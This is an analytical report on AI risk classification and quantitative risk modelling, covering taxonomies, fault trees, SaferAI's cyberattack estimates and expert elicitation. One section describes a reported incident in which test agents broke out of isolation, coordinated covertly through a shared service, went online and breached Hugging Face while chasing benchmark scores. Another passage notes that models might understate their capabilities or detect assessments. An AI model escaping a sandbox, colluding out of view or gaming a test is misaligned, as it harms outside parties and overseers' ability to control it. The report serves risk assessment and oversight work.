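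In their database, AI systems cause 41% of the risks and humans 39%. Intentional risks make up 34% and unintentional ones 35%. Only 13% occur before deployment, compared with 62% after. The remaining 20% to 31%, depending on the question, went under "Other" because they were ambiguous or had some different cause. The researchers recorded each risk as its source presented it, and many sources were vague. These figures count the risks people have written about, so they don't measure how likely or harmful those risks are.

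Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate AI risks by three causes. Misuse is deliberate harm by people, misalignment is harm from systems that pursue the wrong goals, and systemic risks arise when AI becomes part of an economy or political system. They chose these causes to show where someone could intervene, and they acknowledge that most real risks combine several.

Grey and Segerie's scheme has no obvious place for a simple mistake, such as software missing a tumour because the scan was blurred. Nobody misused the software, and it was not pursuing a goal of its own. They treat accidents as an "amplifier" that makes other risks worse. Yet "lack of capability or robustness" is the largest of the 24 kinds of risk in Slattery and colleagues' database, with 9% of the entries.

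### Aspects and dimensions

Engineers assessing a nuclear power plant can list its parts, estimate how often each one fails and combine the failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method does not work for modern AI. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known functions and failure rates, and an AI system may get around a safeguard in ways its designers did not anticipate.

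The PRA for AI framework lists aspects of an AI system and its surroundings in four groups: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Impact domains are the places where harm ends up, such as a person's health or a society's institutions. The assessor asks what harm an aspect could lead to and which aspects could lead to a given harm. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, PRA for AI's web page about the framework, classes "programmatic tool use", the skill of using software tools, as a capability and "tool accessibility", having those tools available, as an affordance.

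A long list of aspects is useful for seeking hazards that nobody has considered, but it is a poor way to label an event because any serious event involves many aspects.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives each risk a profile on seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether the harm is deliberate or accidental.
- **Competency:** whether the system succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want.
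- **Entity:** whether humans, AI or a combination cause the harm.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is involved or several.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a simple chain of events or comes from feedback and interacting failures.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

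Entity has three values and the other dimensions have two each, so there are 192 possible profiles. The missed tumour fits this scheme as an accidental failure.

Chin also lists safeguards for many of the values. These include checks on customers' identities for deliberate harm and maps of which agents interact for harm involving several agents. But "single agent", "internalized" reach and "first-order" have no safeguards of their own, so an assessor who assigns one of these values learns little about what to do.

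Assessors may also classify the same risk differently. Chin describes CBRN attacks as deliberate, competent, human-caused, single-agent, linear and first-order, with a reach limited to those involved. The limited reach is surprising because most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in the attack.

### Properties that change a mechanism

An assessor can use a classification to identify what kind of hazard a system presents. The severity of the hazard also depends on the system's technical and physical properties, and each property matters more for some mechanisms than for others.

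| Property | Mechanism it affects | Can anyone measure it today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | Misuse, by putting the model beyond the developer's control | Yes for whether the weights are public; no for how many people run private copies |
| Cost of running another copy | Misuse on a large scale; many agents working on one goal | Yes, from the price of computing time |
| Hardware needs | Misuse and theft, by limiting who can run the model; concentration of power among those who can | Yes, but the answer goes out of date as engineers make models more efficient |
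| Speed | Attacks and errors that someone has to stop while they are happening | Yes for the system; for the people responding, mostly through exercises |
| Autonomy | Damaging actions that nobody asked for; attacks by people without skills | Partly: testers can see which tasks an agent finishes alone, but results vary with prompts and tools |
| Persistence | Rule-breaking when an agent cannot complete a task legitimately | Partly, by giving agents impossible tasks and counting violations |
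| Memory | Harmful plans that continue from one session to the next | Yes for memory that the developer provides; poorly for memory that agents improvise |
| Tool and internet access | Misuse and unrequested actions, by determining what the agent can reach | Yes for permissions; otherwise only by testing whether an agent can get around them |
| Contact with other agents | Agents spreading discoveries or goals among themselves | Yes for official channels; poorly for improvised ones |

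Some properties make one mechanism worse and another less severe, which an assessor will miss by asking only whether a property is risky. If a company publishes a model's weights, more criminals can use it, but the company also has less power over everyone who depends on the model. Heavy hardware requirements have the opposite effects.

Properties also interact. An autonomous agent can do little damage without tools, and a model with extensive tool access is fairly safe if a person approves every step. The same increase in autonomy can therefore add a great deal of risk to one product and hardly any to another.

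People set several of these properties directly, for example by publishing a model's weights or choosing an agent's tools. An assessor can check these settings, but they show only what someone meant to allow, and a capable agent may find a way to do more.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been unsolvable.

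OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from each other and the internet. Agents that were stuck found weaknesses in a shared service for installing software, and used it to leave messages for each other and get online. They later attacked Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and login credentials. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading, so their detailed findings are less certain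 than these totals.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. They already knew how to produce the secret strings but believed the program would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

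The schemes classify the breach as follows:

| Scheme | Classification of the breach | Safeguards it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code's four risks | Cyber offence, and arguably loss of control | Limits on hacking ability; reliable means of supervision and shutdown |
| OpenAI's Tracked Categories | Cybersecurity | Tighter security; safeguards against misuse and misalignment |
| Sources of risk | A capability, several propensities and several affordances | Further training, isolation and monitoring |
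| Slattery and colleagues' causes | AI; intentional or unintentional; before deployment | Controls that start before release |
| Grey and Segerie's causes | Misalignment | Better training goals; closer supervision |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' aspects | A path from software knowledge and autonomy, through weak access control, to harm to privacy and security | A barrier at any point on the path |
| Chin's dimensions | Accidental, competent, AI-caused, multi-agent, non-linear, spilling over to others, first-order | Maps of how agents interact; investigation of causes |

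The two labels from the EU's list lead to different conclusions about how serious the breach was. As a cyberattack, it was limited. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products. The breach is more worrying as a loss of control, although OpenAI stopped the agents after noticing them. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the larger intrusion into Hugging Face began. Whether those eight days count as a loss of control depends on whether control requires noticing when a system needs to be stopped, or only being able to stop it.

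People can also disagree about intent. Many agents planned to get into Hugging Face and succeeded, so the breach was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but OpenAI neither wanted nor expected it. Slattery and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whose goal counts, so the breach could be classed as either intentional or unintentional. Under Chin's scheme it was accidental, because no human misused the agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the breach, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

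Slattery and colleagues' list of harms puts cyberattacks under "malicious actors & misuse", but no malicious human was behind this breach. An assessor could instead put it under "AI pursuing its own goals" or "multi-agent risks". The choice matters because checks on customers, a standard defence against misuse, are useless when the developer is running the agents.

Sorting by source produces the least disagreement, since everyone can accept that capabilities, propensities and affordances all contributed to the breach. The agents could find unknown security flaws, they kept looking for ways to cheat, and they had access to a shared service connected to the internet. The contributions of these three sources overlap, as those of smoking and polluted air do, because removing any one might have prevented the breach.

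OpenAI has published some evidence about what would have happened otherwise. In a later evaluation, it found that its models' propensity to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both results itself, when it already knew what to look for. The first result also shows how hard it is to separate propensities from affordances, because changing the model's surroundings also changed its behaviour.

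None of the labels in the table covers how OpenAI's staff responded. One team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the breach mainly as a series of missed warnings. Grey and Segerie could record the staff's response as an amplifier. An assessor who classifies only the AI system would overlook it, even though clearer rules about whom to warn might have prevented the attack.

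### How a label affects what people find out

In its first notice, filed under "Security" on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach a security incident. By late August it had concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The distinction had already led OpenAI to leave unreported an event that would have been serious in another category. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and the company did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

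In September OpenAI introduced a separate procedure for disclosing misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports under it. The company is also changing its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite followed the discovery that an upcoming model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

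OpenAI has also begun to describe its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, where isolation matters most, from internal use, where staff test and monitor the model's behaviour, and from public release, which adds the risk of misuse by outsiders. This division fits the Hugging Face breach better than the Tracked Categories do, because the model was dangerous at the research stage, when OpenAI had left out many of the protections it uses for released models.

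### Telling a good division from a bad one

The criteria of little overlap and few gaps apply to AI hazards too. To check for overlap, several assessors can independently categorize the same incident reports and compare their choices. Assessors using the EU's four risks would probably disagree about the Hugging Face breach, while most using Grey and Segerie's causes would choose misalignment. Overlap does less harm when a developer is deciding what to test than when someone adds up the categories, because in testing, a hazard that appears twice only gets attention from two teams.

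Adding an "Other" category makes a classification formally complete, but nobody designs safeguards for that category. If assessors have to put a fifth of their cases in it, they probably need another category or a clearer definition. Some gaps are deliberate, as when OpenAI leaves a danger out of its Tracked Categories because nobody can measure it well. This keeps the thresholds meaningful but can leave a serious danger without one.

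If hazards in the same category need different safeguards, that is a good reason to split the category. Suppose a criminal uses a public chatbot to break into a bank, and an AI agent breaks into the same bank during a company's own test to improve its score. Both are cyberattacks and do the same damage. The developer can train the chatbot to refuse the criminal's requests and can close the criminal's account. Neither measure helps with the test agent, which needs better isolation and someone watching what it does. Anyone choosing safeguards should therefore divide "cyber offence" into at least two categories, though one may be enough for an insurer adding up the bank's losses.

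By the same reasoning, assessors can merge categories that need the same safeguards. If a firewall and a monitor work as well against an agent that is cheating on a test as against one that has misunderstood its instructions, the operator doesn't need to tell the two apart, but the developer does, because they need different training.

Finally, a category should depend on properties that someone could measure. Whether an agent has internet access is easier to measure than whether it has bad intentions. But a property can be measurable long before anyone measures it. OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models compromise infrastructure within about five weeks of linking its agents to the breach. Knowing what had gone wrong must have made the evaluation easier to design, but the company already had the models, the test and the computers it needed.

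## How is one mechanism turned into a risk estimate?

Once assessors have isolated a mechanism, such as criminals using AI to break into companies' networks, they need to estimate how often it causes harm and how much. Few records exist of harm that AI has caused through any one mechanism, so assessors tend to divide the path to harm into steps, estimate a number for each step from whatever evidence they have, and combine the numbers. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the standard ways of doing this.

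### Fault trees and event trees

American regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, experts recognised in 1966 that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. The regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, so they needed probabilities. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues call the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

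An analyst draws a fault tree by starting from the accident and working back to its causes. If a reactor overheats when its main pump and backup pump both fail, the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, multiplying the two rates gives one overheating in 10,000. Either pump might fail because its motor burns out or a valve sticks, so the analyst joins those causes with an OR gate. The analyst draws an event tree by working forwards from an event such as a burst pipe, asking whether the pumps start and the operators respond, and following each combination of answers to a safe shutdown or a damaged core.

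Multiplying is right only if the pumps fail independently. If they share a power cable that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the result from multiplying.

The Reactor Safety Study drew heavy criticism, and the commission rejected part of its findings in 1979. But the study's analysts had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year developed from such events. A study can evidently help people find a danger even if they dispute its probability estimates.

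Fault trees and event trees require a list of possible failures and a failure rate for each part, which nobody can yet supply for a neural network. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a model's decision-making changes with extra training and new releases, so a failure rate measured last year may not apply to this year's version. Failures are also harder to notice than a stuck valve, because a language model's wrong answer can look just like a right one. A reactor has one job, while people use a general-purpose model for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

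These objections apply mainly to trees of the AI system itself. For misuse, an analyst can draw a tree of the attack instead, without breaking the AI system into parts. Criminals have broken into networks for decades, and the security industry keeps records of what they try and how often it works. The analyst then accounts for the AI system only by estimating how it changes those numbers.

### An attack as a product of four numbers

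*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes SaferAI's method. The analyst chooses scenarios, splits each into parameters, and estimates the parameters for a world without AI. The analyst then picks indicators of what an AI system can do, estimates how the parameters change with those indicators, and combines the estimates by simulation.

A scenario specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. SaferAI classifies attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Combining the categories of attacker, target and method gave 560 scenarios, too many to study. The researchers dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that have been common in the past. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*,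 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) settled on nine scenarios, including only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

For each scenario, the analyst estimates four things and multiplies them:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The analyst includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack and no other parameter already covers that failure. For example, if the estimates for the other steps already include the chance of detection, a separate step for evading detection would count that chance twice.

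Attackers sometimes have more than one way to complete a step. For example, a fake email might work 30% of the time and a software flaw 20% of the time. If attackers can try both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If trying one rules out the other, the analyst uses the probability for the one the attackers choose.

In an invented example, twenty criminal groups each make ten attempts a year to hold a small company's files to ransom. An attempt succeeds if the group gets into the network (probability 0.5), reaches the important files (0.4) and encrypts them (0.5). Each success costs the victim $2 million.

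20 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) × $2 million = $40 million

Now suppose that AI raises the number of attempts from 200 to 300 and the probability of reaching the files from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected damage rises to $90 million. Changing one parameter at a time gives the contribution of each:

| What AI changes | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Expected damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
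| Nothing | 200 | 10% | 20 | $40 million |
| Attempts only | 300 | 10% | 30 | $60 million |
| Middle step only | 200 | 15% | 30 | $60 million |
| Both | 300 | 15% | 45 | $90 million |

Each change alone adds $20 million, but together they add $50 million. The other $10 million arises because the 100 extra attempts also have the higher chance of success. One way to divide the $50 million between the changes is to average what each adds when it comes first ($20 million) and when it comes second ($30 million). This average, called the Shapley value, is $25 million for each change. SaferAI uses Shapley values to find which steps account for most of the increase in attackers' chance of success.

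A defender instead needs to know how much damage reversing each change would prevent. Reversing either one while the other remains would reduce the damage from $90 million to $60 million, saving $30 million. As with smoking and polluted air, the two savings add up to more than the whole increase.

The 100 extra attempts could come from ten new groups or from the existing twenty working faster. The damage is the same either way, but refusing to help beginners would do little about experienced criminals who have automated their work. SaferAI therefore estimates the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately.

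### The baseline and the indicators

SaferAI's researchers estimate the baseline risk from police and government statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. A specialist then reviews each scenario. To test whether this review catches errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that a specialist can spot a badly wrong number, though the test was small.

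To estimate what changes when attackers use AI, the analyst needs a measure of what the AI system can do. Murray and colleagues would have liked to use incident reports or experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI, but they found the reports too scarce, and the experiments are expensive and go out of date with each new model. They instead used benchmarks, which are cheap to run on any model, and chose only those that current models could not yet solve completely.

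The researchers selected two of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests whether a model can deceive people, so the estimators had to use a model's scores on hacking problems to infer how much AI would help with a step such as tricking an employee into giving away a password. An AI system could become much better at deception without any change in its benchmark scores or the estimated risk.

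### Asking experts

SaferAI asks experts to judge how a benchmark score translates into a criminal's chance of success, because no formula converts one into the other. The experts typically estimate how likely a given group with full access to an AI system is to complete a given step against a given target, assuming that a particular Cybench task is the hardest the system can reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers fill in the values between them. Each estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two.

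The procedure is a version of the Delphi method. Nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates alone, compared their reasons in a discussion moderated by professional forecasters, and then revised their estimates. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, and the work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

The experts varied widely in how confident they were. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above one. Their estimates also spread out as the benchmark task became harder, which is understandable because they had seen what existing AI systems could do but had to imagine the effects of better ones.

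Researchers can also ask for the final outcome without going through the steps. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. On the assumption that language models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the figure rose to 1.5%. This is a fivefold increase, but the answer does not reveal whether the specialists were thinking of more attackers or more successful ones. (Psychologists have studied separately whether splitting up a question improves people's judgement.)

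### Asking language models

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used language models as estimators. The researchers gave a model five detailed profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. They had it analyse the benchmark task before estimating under each profile, then averaged the results. A human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that this approach is cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and easy to repeat and audit. A single SaferAI scenario can have dozens of parameters, each needing an estimate at several levels of AI capability. Few people know both cybersecurity and AI well enough to make these estimates, and fewer know both AI and biology.

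In the scenario that both groups estimated, the models' probabilities were close to the human experts'. But the models' estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers were much lower, and their estimates of total risk were lower too. The gap grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and the models' estimates also had less uncertainty than the humans'. The lower estimates may be partly justified because winning hacking competitions is different from attacking real companies, a reason given in the models' written explanations. But if the humans were right, anyone who used the models' figures to judge whether an AI system was safe would underestimate the risk.

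Murray and colleagues also checked whether the models' estimates were sensible. The estimates rose with task difficulty and changed in the right direction when attackers became more skilled or defences stronger. They also resembled the estimates from one of two groups of human experts. These checks are useful, but an estimator could pass all of them and still be wrong by a factor of ten at every level.

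Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that using AI to estimate the risk of AI is circular. If a developer's new model tends to understate what it can do, and the developer uses the same model to estimate the risk, this flaw could affect both the benchmark score and its interpretation. More capable models might also recognise a risk assessment and adjust their answers. Using another company's model would help, though many models learn from similar data and may share the same mistakes. Some participants in their workshop were also wary of the method because it is new and lacks empirical support. Jackson and colleagues would not rule it out, because human experts are scarce, but they recommend human oversight and more tests against real outcomes.

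### Combining the estimates

Multiplying only the experts' best guesses discards their uncertainty and may also give the wrong average. Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of attempts is 200, but that it could be as low as 100 or as high as 900. SaferAI fits a curve called the PERT distribution to quantities like this. Its mean is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. In this example the mean is 300, which is 50% higher than the best guess.

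SaferAI combines the experts' estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution, which gives, for example, the probability that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time matters because some experts are more pessimistic than others at every step. If one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.2, averaging at each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's own values first gives 51.2% and 0.8%, which average 26%.

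The simulation shows how unsure the experts are about average damage, but not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. If 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $2 million, but a government or an insurer would care most about the $1 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind, and recommend modelling them separately.

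### Results for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They estimated a much higher risk still for a hypothetical AI system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the seven out of nine result does not imply that AI increases the risk from about three-quarters of all kinds of cyberattack.

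AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. All four parameters contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the scenarios. Among the 14 tactics, AI helped most with gaining initial access, running malicious code, and doing damage in the final stage. The amount of help varied widely within each parameter.

In the scenario that human experts estimated, attackers in the middle of RAND's scale use ransomware against small companies. Without AI, these attackers were more likely to fail at gaining extra access rights on a computer than at spreading from one computer to others. With the AI of late 2025, the order reversed because AI helped much more with gaining access rights. A company that based its defences on older statistics might therefore strengthen the wrong step. The estimated damage also depended much more on BountyBench scores than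 on Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against real incidents, though some checks are possible. For example, one of the models predicts that ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench's tasks. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If those companies looked and found no rise, that would count against the estimates.

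The method may not extend to loss of control, because when an agent does damage that nobody asked for, there are no attackers to count and no history without AI to serve as a baseline. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expected the method to work for all four risks that the EU's Code requires developers to assess, including loss of control. In a discussion below *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, however, SaferAI's researchers write that they are pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach for that risk.

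### When one success makes the next more likely

In the ransomware example, the chance of completing all three steps was 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. This is correct if success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, but the steps are usually related. A company that is easy to break into probably has poor internal defences as well. An attacker skilled enough to get in is also more likely than average to reach the files.

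Suppose half the companies have weak defences, where the three steps succeed with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, and half have strong defences, where they succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. But an attack succeeds 44.8% of the time against a weak company and 0.4% of the time against a strong one, so the overall rate is 22.6%. The expected damage from 200 attempts is therefore about $90 million. Multiplying the averages gives only $40 million because it wrongly assumes the steps are independent, and this underestimates the damage by as much as AI added in the earlier example.

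The three averages alone allow an even wider range. If every attacker who reached the files had also succeeded at the other two steps, the overall chance would be 40%. The overall chance could also be lower than 10%. For example, breaking in noisily might make the first step easier but alert the security staff. Success at the first step would then make success at the next less likely, and multiplying the averages would overestimate the overall chance.

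An analyst can avoid the error by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Of the attackers who get in, 80% are inside a weakly defended company, so their chance of reaching the files is 0.58 rather than 0.4. Attackers who reach the files have about a 0.78 chance of encrypting them. Multiplying these by the 0.5 chance of getting in gives the correct 22.6%. SaferAI defines its step probabilities this way, so multiplying them is sound if the experts picture an attacker who has already come that far rather than an average one.

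AI also links the steps because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If experts have underestimated the model at one step, they have probably underestimated it at the others, and the errors multiply. Most current risk models still treat parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize published attempts to quantify AI risk in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

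The other parameters in SaferAI's formula depend on each other too. A reader of SaferAI's post objected that the number of attacks will rise sharply if attacks become very profitable, but that victims who lose a lot of money will improve their defences. SaferAI's researchers agreed, but were unsure whether adding poorly estimated correlations to the model would be better than leaving them out. A model with five parameters has ten pairs whose correlations might need estimating, and one with ten parameters has 45.

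### Coarse bands and Bayesian networks

Because data are lacking, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors using the PRA for AI framework to place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, and to record their reasons and assumptions. Murray and colleagues describe the suggested calculation for likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that misuse leads to harm. If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 0.0009, which belongs in a band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The second probability would have to change for an agent that causes harm without anyone misusing it.

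Bands let assessors compare very different dangers. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which uses broad categories of likelihood and impact to place pandemics and cyberattacks on the same chart. But bands are too coarse for some decisions. If one band runs from $10 million to $100 million, the ransomware attacks fall into it both before AI ($40 million) and after ($90 million), so the band doesn't show AI's effect. An assessor also couldn't rely on that band to tell whether a safeguard halves the damage. Bands don't remove the problem of combining uncertain numbers. If each of three probabilities could be anywhere within a factor of ten, their product could be anywhere within a factor of 1,000.

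A Bayesian network is a diagram of conditions and events in which arrows show what influences what. Each item has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the items that point to it. In the ransomware example, an analyst would draw an arrow from "strength of defences" to each of the three steps. The network then gives the correct 22.6%. If the analyst learns that an attacker has got in, the network raises the probability that the company's defences are weak.

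*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a threshold at which someone must act, for instance by pausing a model's release or ordering an audit. Its case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates. The main difference is that SaferAI follows particular attacks step by step, while the threshold proposal covers more of the conditions around them, including defensive measures that might offset the attackers' gains.

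The tables double in size with each added yes-or-no condition, so an event that depends on three conditions needs eight probabilities and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The probabilities still have to be estimated, usually by the same few experts.

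### How much detail, and how many scenarios

Splitting a scenario into narrower steps makes each step easier to match with a benchmark or a safeguard, and experts told SaferAI that narrow questions were easier to think about. Murray and colleagues also describe two drawbacks. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, including methods nobody has written down. If the analyst asks about a list of specific methods instead, the list will miss some. Different experts may also picture different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen.

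Errors also compound. If experts overestimate the probability of every step by a tenth, the product of three steps is a third too high, and the product of ten steps is 2.6 times the correct value. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but experts who share a mistaken view of AI will tend to err in the same direction.

Participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that the available data justified more complicated models. They worried that such models would look more accurate than they were and would depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Many preferred to combine several rough sources of evidence and aim for the right order of magnitude. This approach suits comparisons between risks that differ a hundredfold, but it is less helpful to a company choosing which step of a ransomware attack to defend, because a rough overall figure doesn't distinguish between the steps.

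SaferAI's researchers studied some scenarios in detail rather than covering them all, and they do not estimate a total for all cyberattacks. Their selection favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as self-spreading AI programs that attack driverless cars. Within each scenario, they also assume that an attack has no chance of succeeding by a route missing from the model.

Such estimates may therefore be only lower bounds, as the workshop's participants warned. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. A lower bound can still show that expected damage exceeds a limit. If a regulator will tolerate $50 million of damage a year and the scenarios studied so far add up to $90 million, including the missing ones can't bring the total under the limit. But if the scenarios add up to $40 million, the regulator has learned very little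 about whether the limit holds.

Even this reasoning holds only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities and that defences stay the same as AI improves. Both assumptions could make the estimated damage too high, perhaps by more than the missing scenarios would add.

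## Does splitting a judgement into parts make it more accurate?

SaferAI's experts judged a ransomware attack one step at a time, while the specialists in the biorisk survey gave a single estimate of the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic. Psychologists have compared these two ways of asking since the 1970s, mostly with everyday questions about cars, illnesses and magazine sales.

An analyst can split a question by listing the alternative ways something could happen and adding their probabilities, as with the causes under an OR gate. Another method is to break one of those ways into steps that must all occur and multiply the steps' probabilities. Long lists of alternatives tend to raise the estimate, while critics suspect that long chains of steps lower it.

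### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw a diagram without three of the six named branches. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover everything, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause.

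If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". They moved little of it:

| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | First short diagram (29 people) | Second short diagram (26 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown | 34% |
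| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Correct share for "all other problems", going by the full diagram | 8% | 47% | 61% |

In a second study, people who saw a short diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list can therefore distort the total as well as the shares.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The 16 who saw the first short diagram put 22% under "all other problems", but they should have put 44%, judging by the answers of the 13 who saw the full diagram. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same short diagram moved about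 16%. With groups this small, the gap could be partly luck, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust completely.

This is a reason to distrust small numbers in the "other" row of an AI risk estimate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of capability. If OpenAI asked its staff what share of the danger lay outside those three, their answer would probably be too low, even if they knew the subject well.

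### Longer descriptions get higher probabilities

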